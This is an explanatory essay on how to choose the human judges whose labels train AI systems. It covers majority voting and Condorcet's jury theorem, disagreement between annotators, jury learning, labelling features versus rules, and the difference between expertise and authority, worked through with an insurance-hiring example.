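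A company can reduce this problem by telling its experts exactly what to judge and what to ignore. That won't help if the experts share a mistaken theory, as the corn judges did, or if they disagree. Aroyo and Welty's experts agreed on only 30 percent of the sentences, so a developer who wanted an expert answer for the rest would have had to choose one expert or take a vote.

### The majority of many judges

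The mathematical case for voting comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies when one of two answers is correct and every judge has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it. The judges must also be independent, so that one judge being right makes no other judge more likely to be right. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100 percent.

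Suppose three recruiters each judge 60 percent of applicants correctly, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right about an applicant is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time.

| Number of recruiters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, but misled by the same cases | Each right 40% of the time, independently |
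|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 31.7% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 2% |

In the third column, three-quarters of the applications are straightforward, and each recruiter is right about 70 percent of those. The others are misleading, perhaps because the applicants paid somebody to write them, and each recruiter is right about only 30 percent. A large group will be right about almost all the straightforward applications and wrong about almost all the misleading ones, so its accuracy can't rise above 75 percent. Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because recruiters who never speak to one another can still be misled by the same application.

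In the last column, judges are usually wrong, so each additional judge makes the majority less accurate. Recruiters who do well overall can still usually be wrong about one kind of applicant, such as the local graduates in Cowgill's model.

Majorities can also outvote the person who knows best. If one recruiter is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right only 79 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36). If the company knows who the best recruiter is, it should ignore the other two. Defenders of majorities reply that the company often doesn't know. Goldberg, for example, found no reliable way to pick out the most accurate clinicians without using the diagnoses.

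Even with a fixed group of judges, the majority's views on each quality can conflict with its overall decision, which legal theorists call the doctrinal paradox. Suppose the company wants claims handlers who are both careful and good with customers. One recruiter thinks an applicant is both, another thinks she is only careful, and a third thinks she is only good with customers. Two of the three think she is careful and two think she is good with customers, but only one would hire her. A system that combined the majority's views on each quality would accept her, while one trained on the majority's hiring decisions would reject her.

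### What a majority label leaves out

Condorcet's theorem requires that a correct answer exist before anyone votes. If there is no such answer, or if several answers are reasonable, voting can remove a legitimate view just as it removes mistakes. Suppose 20 percent of readers find a comment hateful and the rest do not. "Hateful" wins a majority vote about 10 percent of the time with three randomly chosen readers, and almost never with 101. A system trained only on the winning label has no information about the disagreement.

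Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposes the term "human label variation" for differences in labels that remain when annotators (the people who label data) are doing their best, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank cites a study of language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, that found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of the data. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, not only the one chosen for each item. Researchers still need a way to tell errors from real variation, a problem Plank says they have largely overlooked.

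Aroyo and Welty record how many workers chose each relation instead of selecting one relation as correct. One of their sentences describes how the pesticide DDT was used in World War II to control the insects that spread typhus, when antibiotics were in short supply. Workers disagreed about how this sentence relates antibiotics to typhus, but agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for the disease. The amount of disagreement therefore helps show how clear a sentence is. This evidence supports the claim that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading, but not Aroyo and Welty's stronger conclusion that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". They themselves treat the experts' reading of the haemophilia sentence as a mistake.

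*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets the developer choose whose views count. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with a chosen mix of races and political views. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and reports the median verdict.

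They tested the jury system on comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary system, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, and Black annotators' ratings by 1.12. The jury system reduced these errors to 0.61 and 0.65. When 16 online moderators designed juries, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6 percent of the ordinary system's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about more than usual.

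These reversals show that the choice of judges matters, but not that the juries were right. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist system. They reply that any system that reproduces human decisions already has a jury, which in this dataset was 74 percent White, and that a published list of jurors gives other people something to challenge. The jurors are also only predictions, so unlike real jurors, they can't hear an argument and change their minds.

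Training on all the labels doesn't automatically preserve minority views. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a collection in which three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about 48.7 percent of the training posts. A system trained on majority labels matched the recorded answer for 80 percent of the test posts on which the workers had agreed, but only 58 percent of the posts on which they had disagreed. A system that modelled each worker separately and averaged the predictions did slightly worse on the disputed posts, at 55 percent.

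Part of that gap is unavoidable, because where workers split two to one, three other workers might easily have voted the other way. But carelessness does not seem to explain all the disagreement. Some pairs of workers highlighted exactly the same words to justify their labels, yet one called the post hateful and the other called it offensive. They had apparently noticed the same thing but applied different standards for what counts as hateful. The data don't include the workers' backgrounds, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether the outvoted workers belonged to minority groups.

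A more encouraging result comes from *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which reports that modelling groups of annotators who tend to agree worked better than using majority labels or modelling each person separately. However, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works, finds that researchers have paid too little attention to disagreement that comes from unclear data or badly designed tasks. If two recruiters disagree because the form doesn't say whether "experience" includes unpaid work, the company should fix the form before it models their perspectives.

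### The people affected

People affected by a decision may know something that other judges don't, as patients do about their own pain. Muhumuza and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others, who argue that when few annotators belong to a group, the majority can be systematically wrong about statements that target it. Ten of the moderators in the jury study said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

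If the insurance company let each of its 1,000 applicants decide on their own application, it would probably have to hire nearly all of them, because applicants have an interest in being hired. But people can help set a standard without judging their own cases. Policyholders and current claims handlers could tell the company what good work on a claim looks like, and somebody else could then predict which applicants would work that way.

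It is also hard to decide who speaks for a group, because people in the same group evidently disagreed a good deal in the jury study. Giving the system an annotator's group memberships reduced its average error only from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding that annotator's own past ratings reduced it to 0.61.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a competition to predict individual annotators' labels. The winning system improved a lot when given examples of each person's earlier labels, but hardly at all when given their demographic details, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. On the task of recognising irony, which had 506 annotators, even the winning system got 28.9 percent of individuals' labels wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. An organisation that wants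 to know what affected people think therefore has good reason to ask many of them directly.

The people best placed to judge abusive material are also those it is most likely to hurt. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend giving them fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and the freedom to decline.

An organisation must also decide what to do when affected groups disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had rules that marked as unsafe some items the majority had called safe. The paper suggests adding these rules to the majority's, so that an item counts as unsafe if any group would flag it. This protects a minority that wants more material removed, but not one whose ordinary slang sounds offensive to everyone else, because the added rules can only make the system stricter.

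### Judges under better conditions

A developer could ask what anyone would conclude if nothing distorted their judgment, instead of choosing among groups of people. Hume's true judges are one version of this idea. A stricter version is the *ideal observer theory*, and Kawall describes a 1952 paper by the philosopher Roderick Firth as perhaps its best-known explicit defence. On Firth's account, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake or passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right.

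The theory adds nothing to a plain prediction, such as whether an applicant will stay for two years, since the observer would know the answer. It is more useful for questions of value. If the company has to decide how to weigh speed against fairness to customers, the theory gives it a reason to discount the opinion of a manager whose bonus depends on speed.

Critics ask who decides which traits are ideal. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* answers that psychologically healthy people identify the traits they admire in a judge, and people with those traits then say what an ideal observer would be like. The theory therefore starts from real people, but someone still has to decide who counts as healthy.

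A more practical difficulty is that no ideal observer is available to label data, and anyone who guesses what one would say has to rely on their own judgment. A company can still remove known faults from its recruiters' working conditions, because it can recognise that tiredness is a bad reason for a rejection without knowing what the right decision was. For example, it can hide applicants' names, allow more time, and have recruiters read some applications again a week later.

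Letting judges discuss a case can improve their judgments or make them worse. A recruiter who has spotted a forged reference can tell the others, which gives them more information. But discussion also makes their judgments less independent, and a confident recruiter can spread a mistake. A company can get both independent judgments and better-informed ones by recording each recruiter's judgment before and after the discussion.

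### Asking about features and asking about a rule

The wording of the question also affects judgment. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a developer asks people about the facts and lets a computer apply the rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

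The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and divided online workers into two groups. One group did not see the rule and only said whether each of three features was present. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

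People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they judged the features, though the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 37.8 percent of the meals, the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain. A third group, which judged the features after learning what the judgments were for, still gave different answers from the group that judged the rule.

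Systems trained on the two kinds of label differed in the same way. When tested against people's direct judgments of whether new items broke the rule, the systems trained on features wrongly reported more violations in all four settings. Training on features reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels. On the comments, training on direct judgments instead improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 percent.

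The insurance company could make this mistake with a rule against applicants who have long, unexplained gaps in their work history. Recruiters who were asked only whether an application showed a long gap might say yes to a gap of seven months. The same recruiters might say no if they had to decide whether the application broke the rule, knowing that a yes would keep the applicant from getting the job. A system that applied the rule using their answers to the first question would reject this applicant.

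Someone could object that the lenient answers are mistaken and that a computer should apply the rule as written. The experiment can't settle this, because it used the direct judgments as its ground truth. Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question which method is correct. They suggest that people gave items the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone does more harm than misdescribing a picture. That would be a sensible reason for leniency, and a developer who collects only answers about features loses that leniency without noticing. The workers all came from one online platform and applied invented rules, so the gap between the two methods may be larger or smaller among professional judges.

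### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Knowing whose judgment is best does not settle who may make the decision. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should rule because they know best. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

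Knowledge still matters in Estlund's account. A properly run jury trial creates a duty to respect its verdict, even when the verdict is wrong, so a jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent may not simply open the cell. But the trial has this authority partly because evidence and cross-examination make it better at finding the truth than a coin toss, which people would have much less reason to obey.

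Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including some who are mistaken. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he considered giving economists or college graduates more political power. He wrote that even if they know more, others could reasonably worry that educated people share some unnoticed bias. The economist Bryan Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and said that some bosses are legitimate, but that expertise alone does not make them so.

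Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that the political philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. This kind of argument requires only that incompetence can take away someone's right to rule, not that expertise can give anyone that right. Estlund's worry still applies, because somebody would have to decide who is incompetent, and the people excluded could reasonably dispute the test.

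The same distinction applies in hiring, although an employer is not a state and people choose whether to apply for its jobs. Suppose the insurance company's directors have made a branch manager responsible for choosing claims handlers. In predicting whether past applicants would do the job well, the manager was right 65 percent of the time and an outside psychologist was right 80 percent of the time. They now disagree about an applicant whom the manager wants to hire. If their errors are independent, the psychologist is right in about 68 percent of such disagreements (0.28 ÷ 0.41).

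The psychologist probably knows the answer, but only the manager may make the offer. The manager would usually be wise to take the psychologist's advice. If the manager hires the applicant against that advice, the psychologist has no right to cancel the offer, even if the new employee turns out to be hopeless. The directors can later ask the manager to explain the choice.

A developer building a system to predict job performance should therefore prefer the psychologist's judgments to the manager's as labels, since authority doesn't make the manager's predictions more accurate. Records of actual performance are better labels than either. But skill at prediction doesn't give the psychologist any special right to decide whether the company should value quick settlements over thorough ones. That choice belongs to the directors, within the law, and they should hear from the policyholders and staff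 it affects.

Making someone accountable can also distort their judgment. A manager who fears blame may hire a graduate of a famous university over a better local candidate, because the graduate is easier to defend if the hire goes wrong. Directors can weaken this incentive by reviewing how a whole year's hires turned out, instead of looking for someone to blame after each failure.

If the company replaces the manager with a system that copies the manager's decisions, the system can't answer to the directors or to a rejected applicant. Gordon and colleagues warn that online platforms might use a simulated jury to avoid blame for removing people's posts, and insist that the organisation using such a system remains responsible for its decisions. The insurance company would still need a named person who can overrule the system and must explain its rejections.
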